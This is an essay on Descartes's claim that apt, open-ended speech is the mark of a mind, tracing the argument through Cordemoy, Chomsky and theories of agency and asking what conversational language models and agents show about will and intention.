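# Descartes on Language and the Will, and What Speech Shows about Agency in Humans, Animals and AI

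## Will, agency, intention and language models

René Descartes (1596–1650), a French philosopher and mathematician, held that people can reply sensibly to anything said to them, and that no machine or animal can. Later readers took this open-ended use of speech as the mark of free will. Their argument matters again because computer programs now hold long conversations. It also bears on older disputes about what animals want and about people who can no longer speak.

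Suppose a man in the street asks a stranger for the time, and she sees from her watch that it is ten past four. She may tell him so, say that it is five to get rid of him, suggest that he buy a watch, ask whether he is lost, or walk on without a word. His question doesn't determine which of these she does. By contrast, the speaking clock, a recorded announcement that telephone companies have long offered, tells callers the time and cannot lie, tease them or refuse.

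The woman's replies are both varied and apt. She might have given any of several, and each of them, even the rude one, makes sense as a reply to the question. Neither feature proves much on its own. A man who rolled a die to pick his answer would also give replies that the question did not fix, and the recording's answer is perfectly apt. Descartes thought that only a mind could produce both together. His reasons are easier to understand given how much of the rest of human life he was willing to explain mechanically.

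### Bodies, minds and the odd case of speech

At school Descartes learned Aristotelian philosophy, which explained living things by their souls. A rabbit grew, fed and fled because it had a rabbit's kind of soul, an active principle that organised its matter and guided its behaviour. Descartes rejected this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* (2008) describes his physics, in which there is one kind of matter. It takes up space, and its parts have size, shape, position and motion and push one another according to fixed laws. Mechanism is the view that such parts and motions fully explain what a thing does. Because Descartes denied that animals have souls, he had to explain everything they do mechanically, a task he welcomed, as Hatfield notes in *Animals* (2008).

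Descartes also explained much of human movement mechanically. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), he argued that the heart's motion follows from the arrangement of its parts as necessarily as a clock's follows from its weights and wheels. He thought the nerves were thin tubes carrying "animal spirits", by which he meant a very fine, fast-moving matter from the blood. On his account, when these spirits flow into a muscle, it swells and shortens, which moves a limb. A disturbance at the eye or the skin can redirect the flow and so move the limb without any thought.

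In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649, in Jonathan Bennett's 2010 English version), Descartes described a man who thrusts his hand at a friend's face in fun. The friend knows that no blow is coming and tries to keep his eyes open, but they shut anyway. Descartes reasoned that the friend's soul cannot be the cause of the blink, because the blink goes against his volition. People who fall throw out their hands in the same way. Elsewhere he added walking and even singing, when people do them without paying attention. He compared a living body to a wound-up watch and a dead one to a broken watch. On his account, the soul leaves because the bodily machine has stopped, and its departure is not what makes the body go cold.

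Descartes held that anything in us that a lifeless body could also have, such as heat or movement, belongs to the body, and that anything we cannot conceive of a body having belongs to the soul. He assigned all thought to the soul and divided it between two powers, the intellect and the will. The intellect perceives, as when it represents to someone that the hands of her watch stand at ten past four. The will responds to what the intellect presents by affirming it, denying it, doubting it, wanting it or choosing to act. John Cottingham's essay *Cartesian Autonomy* quotes Descartes's last book, which describes the will as "by its nature so free that it can never be constrained".

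Dualism is the doctrine that mind and matter are two different kinds of thing. Descartes first argued for it from doubt. He could doubt that he had a body but not that he existed and was thinking, so he concluded that he was a thing whose whole nature is to think. The inference fails, as a counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Descartes shows. The Joker, face to face with Batman, cannot doubt that Batman exists but can doubt that Bruce Wayne does, although they are the same man. Descartes later rebuilt the argument on the claim that he clearly perceived the essence of each, mind as thinking and without extension, and matter as extended and unable to think. Even if this second version works, it does not establish which other bodies have minds joined to them. To judge that, he needed something he could observe from outside, and he settled on speech, together with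 the general adaptability of human action.

Speech seemed special to Descartes because he thought a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular thing it does. A blink, for example, has its own route from eye to eyelid. An engineer could build a talking machine in the same way, so that it said one phrase when touched in one place and a different phrase when touched in another. But there is no end to what people may say to such a machine, and every remark calls for a reply that fits it. Descartes argued that no body could hold enough separate arrangements for every action, and although he was discussing action in general, the argument also applies to speech. He therefore proposed the language test, by which a thing has a mind if it arranges words so as to reply aptly to whatever people say to it.

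Descartes's argument from language rests largely on an estimate of what machines can do. A machine that refuted this estimate would leave his argument for dualism as good or bad as before. Conversely, a reader can reject the immaterial soul and still ask what a person's answer shows about her. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised an early objection to dualism when she asked Descartes how a mind with no extension could act on extended matter, as it must when a decision to answer moves the speaker's tongue. Descartes admitted to her that he had no good reply, and some of his followers concluded that God causes the movement on each occasion.

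### Will, agency and intention

In everyday talk these words run together, and they come apart in cases that matter.

Will is the power to choose, affirm, deny or refrain. A woman who sees on her watch that it is ten past four and decides not to tell anyone exercises her will, though a bystander hears nothing. Descartes distinguished the will from the passions, which are states the soul undergoes, such as fear, hope or joy. In his account, when a man meets a fierce animal, the same rush of spirits frightens him and makes his legs run, without any contribution from his soul. The fear then disposes him to want to keep running, and this wanting is an act of the will.

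Agency is a wider concept. It is the capacity to act for goals or reasons of one's own, it comes in degrees, and on most views it does not need language. For example, a dog might take its lead off the hook and drop it at its owner's feet, then pick it up and push it into her hand when she does not stir. The dog has no words, but its behaviour has an aim and changes when the first attempt fails.

Philosophers disagree about how much to read into the dog's behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory explains an action by the desires, beliefs and intentions that cause it. Donald Davidson, who laid the groundwork for that theory, thought that only human beings have such attitudes, because having them requires competence in a language. If he was right, full agency requires language, and the dog does not have full agency. Colin Allen and Marc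 Bekoff hold instead that we may ascribe such states to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behaviour. That standard can be hard to apply. Kim Sterelny has argued that behaviour plausibly explained by a desire can sometimes be explained equally well by a drive, a more basic mechanism that represents nothing. The dog may want a walk, or six o'clock may make it restless and the lead may be part of the routine.

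Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues count even bacteria as agents in a minimal sense, because a bacterium regulates its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself alive. By the same standard, they deny even minimal agency to artificial systems, which have no metabolism to maintain. This reason for doubting machine agency does not depend on how well a machine talks, but it will not persuade someone who does not tie agency to life.

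An intention is a commitment to act, and it guides later conduct. Suppose the man who asked for the time intends to catch the 4:15 train. He could have wanted to catch it and done nothing. Because he intends to, he asks the time, walks faster, turns down a coffee and makes no other plans for half past four. Davidson at first held that an intention consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Michael Bratman and others replied that intentions play a role in planning that a desire and a belief cannot, and many philosophers of action now agree.

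A person can also do one thing intentionally and, in the same movement, do another unintentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency gives the standard example of a person who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. This often happens in speech too. The woman who says "ten past four" means to help, but she may also be letting a thief know that she owns a good watch. So even a complete account of the effects of someone's words is not an account of what she intended by them.

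### Two senses of "tool of agency"

The phrase "tool of agency" can mean that language is an instrument an agent uses to get things done. A man learns the time by asking for it, and a captain turns a ship by giving an order. The phrase can also mean that language is evidence that helps others detect an agent. People easily shift between these meanings because, in ordinary life, the person we hear speaking is also the one using the words.

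The speaking clock shows that language can serve as an instrument without an agent in the device that produces it. The telephone company uses the recording to inform callers, but a caller would be mistaken to conclude that somebody at the other end was looking at a watch. Agents made the recording, including the engineers and the person who lent the voice, but there is none in the apparatus that now produces the sound. Agency can also be present without language. A dog doesn't tell us its aims in words, so we learn about them from what it does with its lead.

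How good the evidence is depends on a comparison, which Bayes's rule makes exact. Let S be the observation that a thing replies aptly in open-ended conversation, and A the hypothesis that it is an agent. Then:

odds of A given S = odds of A beforehand × (probability of S if A is true ÷ probability of S if A is false)

Suppose the odds that a speaker is an agent start out even. If agents converse sensibly a thousand times as often as non-agents do, hearing sensible conversation raises the odds to a thousand to one. If they do so only twice as often, the odds rise to two to one. In 1637 nobody had met a thing that conversed sensibly and had no mind, so the probability of a non-agent doing so seemed close to zero, and speech was almost conclusive evidence of agency. That probability rises once people can build things that talk well whether or not they are agents. The same conversation is then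 weaker evidence of agency, though this doesn't show that the speaker is not an agent. If agents and non-agents are equally likely to talk this way, the conversation doesn't change the odds, and settling the question requires other evidence.

### How language models and language agents work

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text. For each stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability another time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands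 of specialised chips. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

Further training turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Developers reward outputs that human judges prefer and penalise less preferred ones. For mathematics and computer code, they can reward correct answers. They also train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the answer. A model produces these steps token by token, as it does the rest of its output.

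If someone asks a language model for the time, the most likely first word of the reply might be "It", with "I" slightly less likely and "Sorry" less likely again. The model usually selects the word partly at random, so the same question may get an answer on one occasion and an apology on the next. This variation is random in the way a die roll is. Unlike a die roll, however, the reply fits the question, and that fit comes from the model's weights.

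In the simplest case, a chatbot is a language model that replies to each message and then does nothing until the user writes again. A language agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. Developers connect the model to software, known as scaffolding, that supplies tools such as a web browser, control of a computer and a memory. The user states a goal in plain language, and the model writes a next step. The software carries out that step and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes another step.

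A chatbot with no access to a clock can only produce words about the time. A language agent that a traveller has told to get him home by six can look up the time, find that the 4:15 train has gone, and buy a ticket for the 4:45. Its words are instruments in the plain sense that they cause a payment to be made. The traveller supplied the goal, and the agent's actions do not settle whether it also has that goal in the way that the man hurrying to the station has one.

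## What Descartes wrote about speech, thought and the will

Descartes wrote several times about talking machines and speechless animals between 1637 and 1649. He first proposed two tests for a mind but later relied on speech alone. He also said flatly at first that animals have no reason, then later admitted that nobody could prove it. These passages hardly mention the will, and readers who find it there are mostly reading it in from his other books.

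### Two tests for a machine

In *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes asked readers to imagine two machines. One has the organs and outward shape of a monkey, and he thought nobody could tell it from a real monkey, since on his view a monkey is a machine. The other looks like a human being and copies human behaviour as closely as possible. He thought two tests would always show that this one was not a real human.

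Descartes's first test is the language test. A machine fails it because it cannot respond to the meaning of everything people say in its presence, which Descartes thought even the dullest human beings can do.

He had introduced the test differently, saying that the machine could never use words or signs to declare thoughts to others. The University of Pittsburgh's *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* calls this the "intuitive uncritical" formulation and the one about answering the "critical" formulation. To check whether a machine is declaring its thoughts, an observer must already know whether it has any, but she can check whether its answers fit the questions without knowing this.

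The action test covers the rest of what a body does. A machine may do several things as well as people do, or better, but it will fail at others, and those failures show that it acts from the arrangement of its organs and not from knowledge. Descartes argued that a body cannot hold a separate arrangement for every action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation. So he was unimpressed that a clock keeps time better than a person can. If skill at one task proved that a thing had a mind, the clock would have more mind than its owner and would outdo him at everything else.

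The weak premise is that each action needs its own arrangement. Within a decade Blaise Pascal, a younger French mathematician, had built a machine that could add any numbers that fitted on its dials, without a separate part for each sum. Adding is much simpler than conversation, but a fixed set of parts can evidently handle far more cases than it has parts, so we cannot tell what a machine can do by counting its arrangements.

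In his action test, Descartes called a machine with enough arrangements of organs "morally impossible", which is a weaker claim than calling it a contradiction. In the French edition of his *Principles of Philosophy* (1647), he explained moral certainty as certainty sufficient for the conduct of life. People who have never been to Rome are morally certain that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so could, strictly speaking, have deceived them. Cottingham, in *Immaterial soul and embodied human being*, accordingly gives the phrase as "for all practical purposes impossible". So Descartes was making a very confident judgement about what anyone could build. About speech, he wrote that nobody can conceive of such a machine, which sounds stronger, but the only reason he gave was the one about the arrangement of organs.

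Immediately after stating the two tests, Descartes applied them to animals. Magpies and parrots do not talk, although they can pronounce words and so have the organs for it. People born deaf and mute lack the use of those organs, yet they invent signs and make themselves understood to anyone who has time to learn their signs. Descartes took this to prove that animals have no reason at all, not merely less than humans. He argued that speaking takes very little reason. Animals of one species differ among themselves as people do, so if monkeys had some reason, the best of them ought to talk as well as the slowest child, and none does. This argument works only if the gap between two species is no wider than the spread within one. Otherwise, the cleverest member of a species with a little reason might still fall short of the least able human speaker.

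On Cottingham's reading, Descartes brought in an immaterial soul to explain what physical science could not. That fits the order of the *Discourse*, which discusses the soul after the machines and the animals. Descartes concluded there that the rational soul cannot come from the power of matter and must be specially created. This conclusion goes further than his tests, which had shown at most that no machine could in practice have enough parts. If a later science explained speech by the workings of matter, the soul would no longer be needed to explain it, although Descartes had other arguments for the soul.

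### Signs that answer and signs that only express

Descartes had to say more exactly what counts as speech when he wrote to William Cavendish, Marquess of Newcastle, in 1646 to disagree with Michel de Montaigne and others who credited animals with understanding. Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language* prints a long extract. Descartes began with the things people do without thinking, and repeated a story that sleepwalkers sometimes swim across streams in which they would drown if awake. He argued from this that no outward action can show that a body contains a thinking soul, except for words or other signs that are relevant to some topic and do not express a passion.

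In 1637 Descartes had treated adaptable behaviour across the whole of life as a sure and independent mark of a mind, but he now dropped this action test and accepted only signs. He did not explain the change. Perhaps the sleepwalkers had persuaded him that a body can do more without thought than he had once allowed.

Descartes required speech to be relevant in order to exclude parrots, which repeat their phrases whatever is going on around them, but not people he called mad. A man who believes he is made of glass might explain, when offered a chair, that he would shatter if he sat down. His answer is relevant, although he does not follow reason. Since Descartes counted this as speech, his test must be for thought, even very bad thought, and not for good reasoning.

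The trained magpie is a harder case, because it says "good day" when it sees its mistress coming, so it might pass a test of relevance alone. Descartes excluded it by also requiring that the sign express no passion. If the mistress has always given the bird a titbit for saying "good day", the greeting expresses its hope of eating, and he held that hope can move an animal's body without any thought. He explained in the same way everything that people teach dogs, horses and monkeys to do.

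Deaf people who sign meet both conditions. Descartes wrote "words or other signs" so that the test would not depend on having a voice. The signers he described had invented their own signs, so training could not explain their signing.

Read strictly, the condition about passion would exclude a hungry man's request for bread along with the magpie's words, because the request expresses his hunger. Descartes can reply that the same man also says things that have nothing to do with his appetites, and that he needs only some such remarks to pass. A more serious risk is circularity. Descartes meant the condition to rule out "whatever can be taught by training to animals". If every sign that an animal learns for a reward counts as the expression of a passion, then no trained animal could pass. The condition is fair only if some possible behaviour would satisfy it, such as a magpie using a call to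 inform another magpie about something that neither of them wanted or feared. Descartes seems to have had such a case in mind, since he wrote that nobody had ever known an animal to use a sign to make other animals understand something that expressed no passion.

He also considered the suggestion that animals talk among themselves in languages we do not understand. He answered that dogs and some other animals express their passions to us, and would express their thoughts too if they had any.

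### What Descartes conceded to Henry More

Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher, admired Descartes and kept his portrait in his chamber, but he hated Descartes's doctrine that animals are machines. *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine* (Cohen, 1936) translates the relevant parts of their letters. In December 1648 More called the doctrine "deadly and murderous". He asked how a parrot could imitate our voices if it did not hear them, and why anyone should deny that it knows it wants the food it gets by talking. He also described a starving dog that steals a morsel and creeps away with its head down, as if it knew it had done wrong.

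Descartes replied to More on 5 February 1649. He distinguished two sources of movement, one in the animal spirits and the layout of the body, the other in the mind. He had found that the bodily source could account for everything animals do, including the cunning of foxes. He concluded that nobody can prove that animals think, but added that nobody can prove that they do not, because the human mind cannot reach inside them. As Cohen points out, he had earlier told critics of his *Meditations* that he had a proof that animals do not think, and that no one had refuted it. In the letter to More, he said only that they probably do not.

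The arguments Descartes weighed about whether animals think vary greatly in quality. He acknowledged that animals have eyes, ears and tongues like ours, and so appear to feel as we do. But he thought it odd to give immortal souls to worms, gnats and caterpillars, and had earlier made the same point to Newcastle about oysters and sponges. The argument about souls will persuade only someone who believes that whatever thinks is immortal. He also argued that if people can build automata that move without thought, nature should be able to build better ones.

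Descartes wrote that during convulsions the bodily machine often moves more violently, and in more diverse ways, than it usually does with the help of the will. If he is right, varied movement alone is not a sign of thought or will, and speech must be special because of how it fits what other people say.

Descartes's main reason for holding that animals lack thought was that they lack speech. He argued that no one had ever observed an animal indicate, by voice or sign, something that only thought could explain. He told More that language is "the one certain indication" of thought hidden in a body.

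More was not satisfied, and wrote in March that dogs nod yes with their tails and touch their master's elbow with a paw when he forgets to feed them. He also pointed out that babies do not speak for months, yet Descartes presumably believed that they had rational souls. Descartes answered in April that the wagging tail only accompanies a passion. He said he would not judge that babies had minds unless he saw that they were of the same nature as adults, whereas animals never grow up to give any certain sign of thought.

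With this answer, the test no longer excludes babies, but it now applies to kinds of creature rather than to individuals. An individual's silence doesn't count against it if others of its kind speak. Since a baby cannot speak, we need something besides speech to tell which kind it belongs to.

Henry More suspected that Descartes had described animals as machines to protect the immortality of the human soul. The *Discourse* gives this some support. Descartes warned there that people who think animal souls are like ours may conclude that they have no more to hope for or fear after death than flies and ants do. He also told More that his opinion cleared people of any suspicion of crime when they killed and ate animals. Descartes plainly preferred one conclusion. That doesn't weaken his arguments, but it is a reason to check his estimates of what is likely.

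### Does speech show a will?

Cottingham remarks in *'The only sure sign …'* (1997) that many current debates about thought and language are influenced by what Descartes "said, or is supposed to have said". Much of the idea that speech is a mark of free will comes from what he is supposed to have said.

Descartes framed both tests in terms of thought, reason and knowledge. He mentions the will just before them, when he reports having explained how our bodies can move "without being led by the will", so he had voluntary movement in mind as a contrast with machinery. But he identified knowledge as what the human-shaped machine would lack. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours*, reads the phrase about declaring our thoughts as requiring the machine to express a thought "of its own volition". The word "volition" is Carchidi's, though declaring something normally involves meaning to declare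 it.

At twenty-three, Descartes wrote in a note quoted by Cohen that the perfection of certain animal actions makes us suspect that animals have no free will. This reasoning is closer to what he later wrote about the clock, which does its one job so well because it can do nothing else, than to his arguments about speech.

A reader has to combine passages from several later books to get from speech to the will. In the Second Meditation, in a sentence that Cohen also quotes, Descartes defined a thinking thing as one that affirms, denies, wills and refuses, among other things. In article 32 of Part One of the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he divided all thought between the intellect and the will. So if apt speech shows that a thinking thing is present, it also shows that a thing with a will is present. In this argument, speech is evidence of will only because it is evidence of thought.

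Descartes connects speech and the will more closely in *Passions of the soul*, where he describes how the soul moves the body. He called volition the soul's only activity, "or at least its main one". He also held that every movement we make without the will depends solely on the layout of the body and the route of the spirits through it. If no bodily layout can produce apt speech, as his language test assumes, then the soul must contribute something. If it contributes by willing, then apt speech always involves an act of will. This is a good argument given his premises, but the reader has to put it together. Anyone who thinks that matter could produce apt speech will reject its first premise.

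In Article 44 of the same book, Descartes described what a speaker wills. When we talk, he wrote, we think only of the meaning of what we want to say, and this makes us move our tongue and lips much faster and better than if we tried to will each movement. In learning to speak, we have come to join the soul's action to the meanings of words instead of to the motions that produce them. He compared this to the way the pupil of the eye works. A person cannot widen her pupil at will, but it widens when she wills to look at something far away. In the same way, a woman who tells a stranger that it is ten past four wills to tell him the time, and her tongue moves by habit.

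This fits the language test. If a speaker's will aims at a meaning, her movements will change whenever the meaning changes, and her words will suit what the other person has asked. But Descartes was explaining how a will he took for granted works through the body, not how to find out whether somebody else has one.

Showing that a speaker has free will takes a further step. In article 37 of Part One of the *Principles*, Descartes wrote that people deserve praise or blame because they act voluntarily. Nobody praises an automaton for making exactly the movements it was designed to make, since it makes them by necessity. The praise goes to the craftsman, who built it freely. A reader can combine this with the tests to argue that whatever speaks aptly is not an automaton, so it does not act by an automaton's necessity and can earn praise. But the article itself does not discuss speech. When Descartes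 gave evidence about the will in *The Passions of the Soul*, he wrote that we experience our volitions as coming directly from our own soul. That experience may satisfy the woman about her own will, but the stranger who hears her answer has no access to it. Article 41 of the *Passions* declares the will free by its nature, but this is a doctrine about all wills and gives the stranger no new observation about hers.

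The Fourth Meditation (1641) makes it awkward to treat open-ended speech as a display of freedom. Descartes described the will as the ability to affirm or deny, to pursue or avoid, without feeling that any outside force determines us. He added that a person can be free without being able to go either way. The more clearly she sees that something is true or good, the more freely she embraces it. Indifference, where no reason pushes her one way more than another, is the lowest grade of freedom. On this account, a woman asked the time is at her freest when she reads her watch and tells the truth, although anyone could have predicted her answer. Readers who find freedom in the variety of things she might have said instead, as Noam Chomsky broadly did in the 1960s, have a different idea of freedom.

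### Cordemoy's test for other people

Géraud de Cordemoy (1626–1684), a Paris lawyer and follower of Descartes, brought the will into the argument explicitly. In *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech* (1668), he began by asking whether the other human bodies around him had souls. Descartes had not used the tests to answer that question. Manning argues in *Descartes, Other Minds and Impossible Human Bodies* that Descartes rejected the natural possibility of a human body without a mind, so other people's minds posed no separate sceptical problem for him.

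Cordemoy resolved to attribute to other bodies only what he could explain by their organs. He could explain eating, sleeping, looking for warmth and running from danger this way, because all of these serve the body. But he also saw people leave food and shelter and go where they were almost certain to die. He knew from his own case that his will could oppose what his body was inclined to do, and he found it hard not to believe that the other bodies moved by "a will like mine". Cordemoy therefore did infer a will from observable behaviour, but from self-endangering action rather than talk. Such action is also poor evidence of a will, because a moth flies into a candle and a follower of Descartes would explain the moth by mechanism alone.

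Cordemoy inferred thought from speech. He granted that an engine might pronounce words, but he believed it would always pronounce them in the same order, as he thought a parrot does, whereas people almost never did. People also responded to the meaning of what he said. He wrote that to speak is not to repeat the words one has heard but "to utter others to their purpose". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Géraud de Cordemoy* describes the distinction behind this view, in which the voice can come only from the body and the meaning joined to it only from the soul. Cordemoy's engine is simpler than Descartes's, which could vary its words according to where someone touched it, so Cordemoy's argument rules out fewer machines.

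Descartes found that he could agree with another person to give a familiar sign a new meaning, and that afterwards only the people who had made the agreement seemed to understand that meaning. He concluded that these people must have reason and thoughts. He could have added that agreeing is an act of choice.

Cordemoy also noticed that he could look cheerful when he was sad, and that other people could too. Sometimes, after a long exchange had convinced him that he and another person understood each other, he perceived that "they had a design to deceive me". Such a design is close to an intention, so perceiving it meant learning more than that the speaker thinks. He would have had to compare what the person said with what she later did or evidently knew, because a single apt reply could not have revealed the design.

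In his summary, Cordemoy wrote that the signs that would convince him must be unrelated to the body's state or its "conservation", meaning its preservation. This is nearly Descartes's rule that signs must express no passion. Carchidi quotes "conservation" as "conversation", which obscures the link to Descartes's rule.

### Three claims and their support

The sufficiency claim is that whatever speaks in an open-ended and apt way has thought and will. Descartes supports the part about thought directly. He told Newcastle that signs that are relevant and express no passion show a soul with thoughts, and he told More that language is a sure sign of thought. Readers have to assemble the support for will from the *Principles* and *The Passions of the Soul*, and it depends on his view that a soul acts by willing.

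The necessity claim is that whatever cannot speak or sign in this way has no thought or will. It does not follow from the sufficiency claim, because a creature that cannot speak or sign might still think and will. To support the necessity claim, Descartes assumed that animals would express their thoughts if they had any, as dogs express their passions. He asserted the necessity claim outright in 1637, called it only probable in 1649, and made an exception for babies. He wrote little about the will of animals beyond the early note on the perfection of their actions, though on his own account a creature without thought would have no will either.

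The no-mechanism claim is that no machine could produce open-ended and apt speech. It rests on the argument in the *Discourse* that a body cannot hold enough arrangements, and on Cordemoy's belief that an engine must keep to a fixed order of words. Descartes called a body with enough arrangements only "morally impossible". Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by their conversation put the no-mechanism claim in question. The sufficiency claim depends heavily on the no-mechanism claim, because Descartes trusted speech as a sign of thought on the ground that nothing without thought could produce it. If a machine did talk as people do, he would have to accept either that the machine thinks or that speech is not a certain sign of thought. The necessity claim would survive in both cases, since a talking machine is no evidence about whether a silent dog thinks.

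## The argument from the free use of language and its critics

Descartes treated apt speech as a sign of thought but did not spell out what it showed about the will. Noam Chomsky, an American linguist, connected speech and the will more directly in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), where he argued that neither people's surroundings nor their bodily states control what they say. If he is right, anyone can observe a kind of freedom by listening to an ordinary conversation. This may not be freedom of the will, and almost three centuries earlier Baruch Spinoza had given a reason to doubt that it is.

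### Chomsky's dispute with Skinner

The argument grew out of a dispute over whether experiments on rats could help explain human speech. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner put a rat in a box with a bar that released a food pellet when pressed, and the rat began to press it more often. If pellets came only while a light flashed, the rat learned to press only then, and Skinner said the light controlled the pressing. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he proposed that a speaker's present surroundings and history of rewards control her words in the same way.

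In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) discussed Skinner's example of a viewer who responds to a painting by saying "Dutch". Skinner thought that subtle properties of the painting controlled this response. But the viewer might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, that it hung too low, or that it reminded her of last summer's camping trip. Skinner could have attributed each remark to a different property of the painting, but only after hearing the remark. An experimenter can predict that a rat will press a bar when a light flashes, but nobody can predict a viewer's remark from the painting in this way. Chomsky added that he had often used the names "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", although neither the man nor the city had ever acted on him as a stimulus.

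These examples count heavily against Skinner's claim that he could predict speech from outside the speaker. They don't show that speech has no causes, and Chomsky did not claim in his review that they did. He wrote there that anyone predicting what a complex organism "(or machine)" will do should expect to need knowledge of its internal structure. A chess program's move depends on its code and stored data as well as on the board. A machine's surroundings may therefore not determine what it does either, so this kind of independence is not by itself a sign of will. In 1959 Chomsky described the factors that Skinner had left out as "no doubt, amenable to scientific study", but he later became much less hopeful about part of the problem.

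### Three features of ordinary speech

Skinner had missed what Chomsky called the creative use of language. Chomsky meant ordinary speech, not literary talent, which he took to be stimulus-free, unbounded and appropriate all at once.

Speech is stimulus-free if neither the speaker's circumstances nor her bodily states determine what she says, though circumstances may prompt her to speak. Asoulin (2013), in *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science*, gives the example of a person who talks about elephants when there are none around, or who stands among elephants and talks about Lorca's poems on New York.

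Speech is unbounded if a speaker can produce and understand an unlimited number of different sentences. Carchidi grants that people rely heavily on stock phrases. But the claim that speech is unbounded is about what people can say, so a person who says "not too bad, thanks" every morning is not a counterexample.

Speech is appropriate if it fits the situation and other people recognise it as something they might have said themselves. Appropriateness is the hardest feature to define. Asoulin borrows an example from the philosophers Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor, who compared "Should we take the lion back to the zoo?" with the same question about a child and about a bus. A listener understands each question differently because she knows that lions, unlike children and buses, often live in cages. Almost any fact about the world might affect how some remark is understood, so nobody could list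 in advance all the circumstances that a remark would fit. Asoulin also observes that when a remark seems out of place, listeners look for an interpretation that makes sense of it. A remark may therefore seem appropriate partly because of the listener's generosity, which makes its appropriateness weaker evidence about the speaker.

All three features must occur together, because simple devices can have any two. A program that strings words into grammatical sentences at random isn't controlled by a stimulus and can produce endless new sentences, but they don't fit the situation. A talking calculator gives an apt answer to any sum, however long, but the sum determines the answer. A doll that plays "Really?", "How interesting" or "I had no idea" at random can reply passably to most remarks, and no remark determines which phrase it plays, but it has only three phrases. Unlike these devices, the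 woman whom a stranger asks for the time can say something new that makes sense as a reply, even though the question doesn't determine what she says.

Much depends on how strongly one reads "stimulus-free". Asoulin quotes Chomsky writing in 1980 that stimulus conditions do not control speech, and in 1996 that speech is "appropriate to circumstances but uncaused". The painting and elephant examples support the 1980 wording but not the word "uncaused". If the woman is annoyed and says "five to" to get rid of the man, her annoyance is an internal state that helped to produce her answer. A speaker's reasons are internal states too, so a claim that no internal state affects speech would imply that reasons don't affect it either. Asoulin gives up the stronger claim. He thinks speech may well have causes but doubts that a science of language could use them.

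### Whether the argument is Descartes's

Historians of linguistics objected almost at once to the word "Cartesian" in Chomsky's title. *Cartesian Linguistics* traced his ideas from Descartes through the French *Port-Royal Grammar* (1660), by Antoine Arnauld and Claude Lancelot, to the Romantics. Jan Miel wrote in 1969 that "Port-Royal linguistics" would be a better name, because the idea of structures underlying a sentence did not come from Descartes. Hans Aarsleff went further in 1970, arguing that there was no historical ground for calling the *Grammar* Cartesian and that John Locke, not Descartes, dominated the study of language in the century after it. Camiel Hamans and Pieter Seuren, in *Chomsky in search of a pedigree* (2010), agreed with earlier critics that Chomsky's attempt to trace this ancestry was a "radical failure", but credited it with reviving interest in the history of linguistics.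 The book has nevertheless had a second life since about 2000, according to *On the reception and revivification of Cartesian Linguistics*.

Chomsky (2009), in *Creative aspect of language use*, a chapter of the reissued book, acknowledges that Descartes "makes only scant reference to language". But he has sometimes read more into those few passages than they contain. Chomsky (2017), in *The Galilean Challenge*, credits the Second Meditation with an argument that human language requires a new creative principle, and quotes Descartes's definition of the will in support. That definition comes from the Fourth Meditation, where Descartes explains how people come to make mistaken judgements, and it does not mention speech. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, also calls the creative use of language the main basis of Descartes's theory of mind and body, although Descartes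 had separate arguments for dualism that did not depend on language.

The historians' complaint weakens the argument's link to Descartes more than the argument itself. Whether people talk in the way Chomsky describes doesn't depend on who noticed it first. But his readers can no longer cite Descartes as an authority for the step from speech to free will.

### What speakers can think, they can say

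Even unbounded speech is limited to the speaker's conceptual range, which is everything she has the concepts to think. Within that range, people can talk about anything and recombine their concepts freely. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans made this free recombination a condition on having concepts at all. According to his generality constraint, anyone who can think that Ann is tired, and who also has the concept of being rich, can think that Ann is rich. Someone who can think of 200 things and 300 properties can then form up to 60,000 simple thoughts, minus any pairings that make no sense, such as a number being asleep. Learning one new property gives her up to 200 more.

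Recombining concepts does not let a speaker express thoughts outside the range those concepts cover. A Parisian in 1637 could have said "the 4:15 train is late", but he could not have meant what a commuter means by it. Chomsky makes a similar point about rats, which never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however long anyone trains them, because they lack the concept of a prime number.

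The boundary is less strict than it looks, because speakers can rely on one another's knowledge. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher whose example Asoulin discusses, could not tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms, since botanists could tell them apart and he was using the word as they did. So a person can talk about something she cannot identify herself, as long as someone else can identify it.

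For the most part, a limited range of concepts restricts which thoughts a person can choose to express or suppress, without impairing the will itself. The Parisian had no thought of the train, so he did not try to mention it and fail. A person whose will was at fault would have the thought, want to keep it to herself, and then hear herself saying it.

An exception arises when the missing concept is the concept of a choice, because acquiring it gives a person a new way to exercise her will. A small child who does not yet understand that people can believe false things may say something untrue, but she cannot set out to deceive anyone. Nor can she refuse to answer a question if she has no idea that declining is allowed, though she may fail to answer it.

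### Counting sentences

A rough calculation shows why Descartes's argument about arrangements of parts seemed strong when applied to speech. Suppose a language has a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and consider strings of exactly ten words in which any word may appear in any place and may repeat. There are 1,000 choices for each of the ten places:

1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ strings

A computer reading a billion of them a second would take about 30 trillion years to finish, more than two thousand times the age of the universe.

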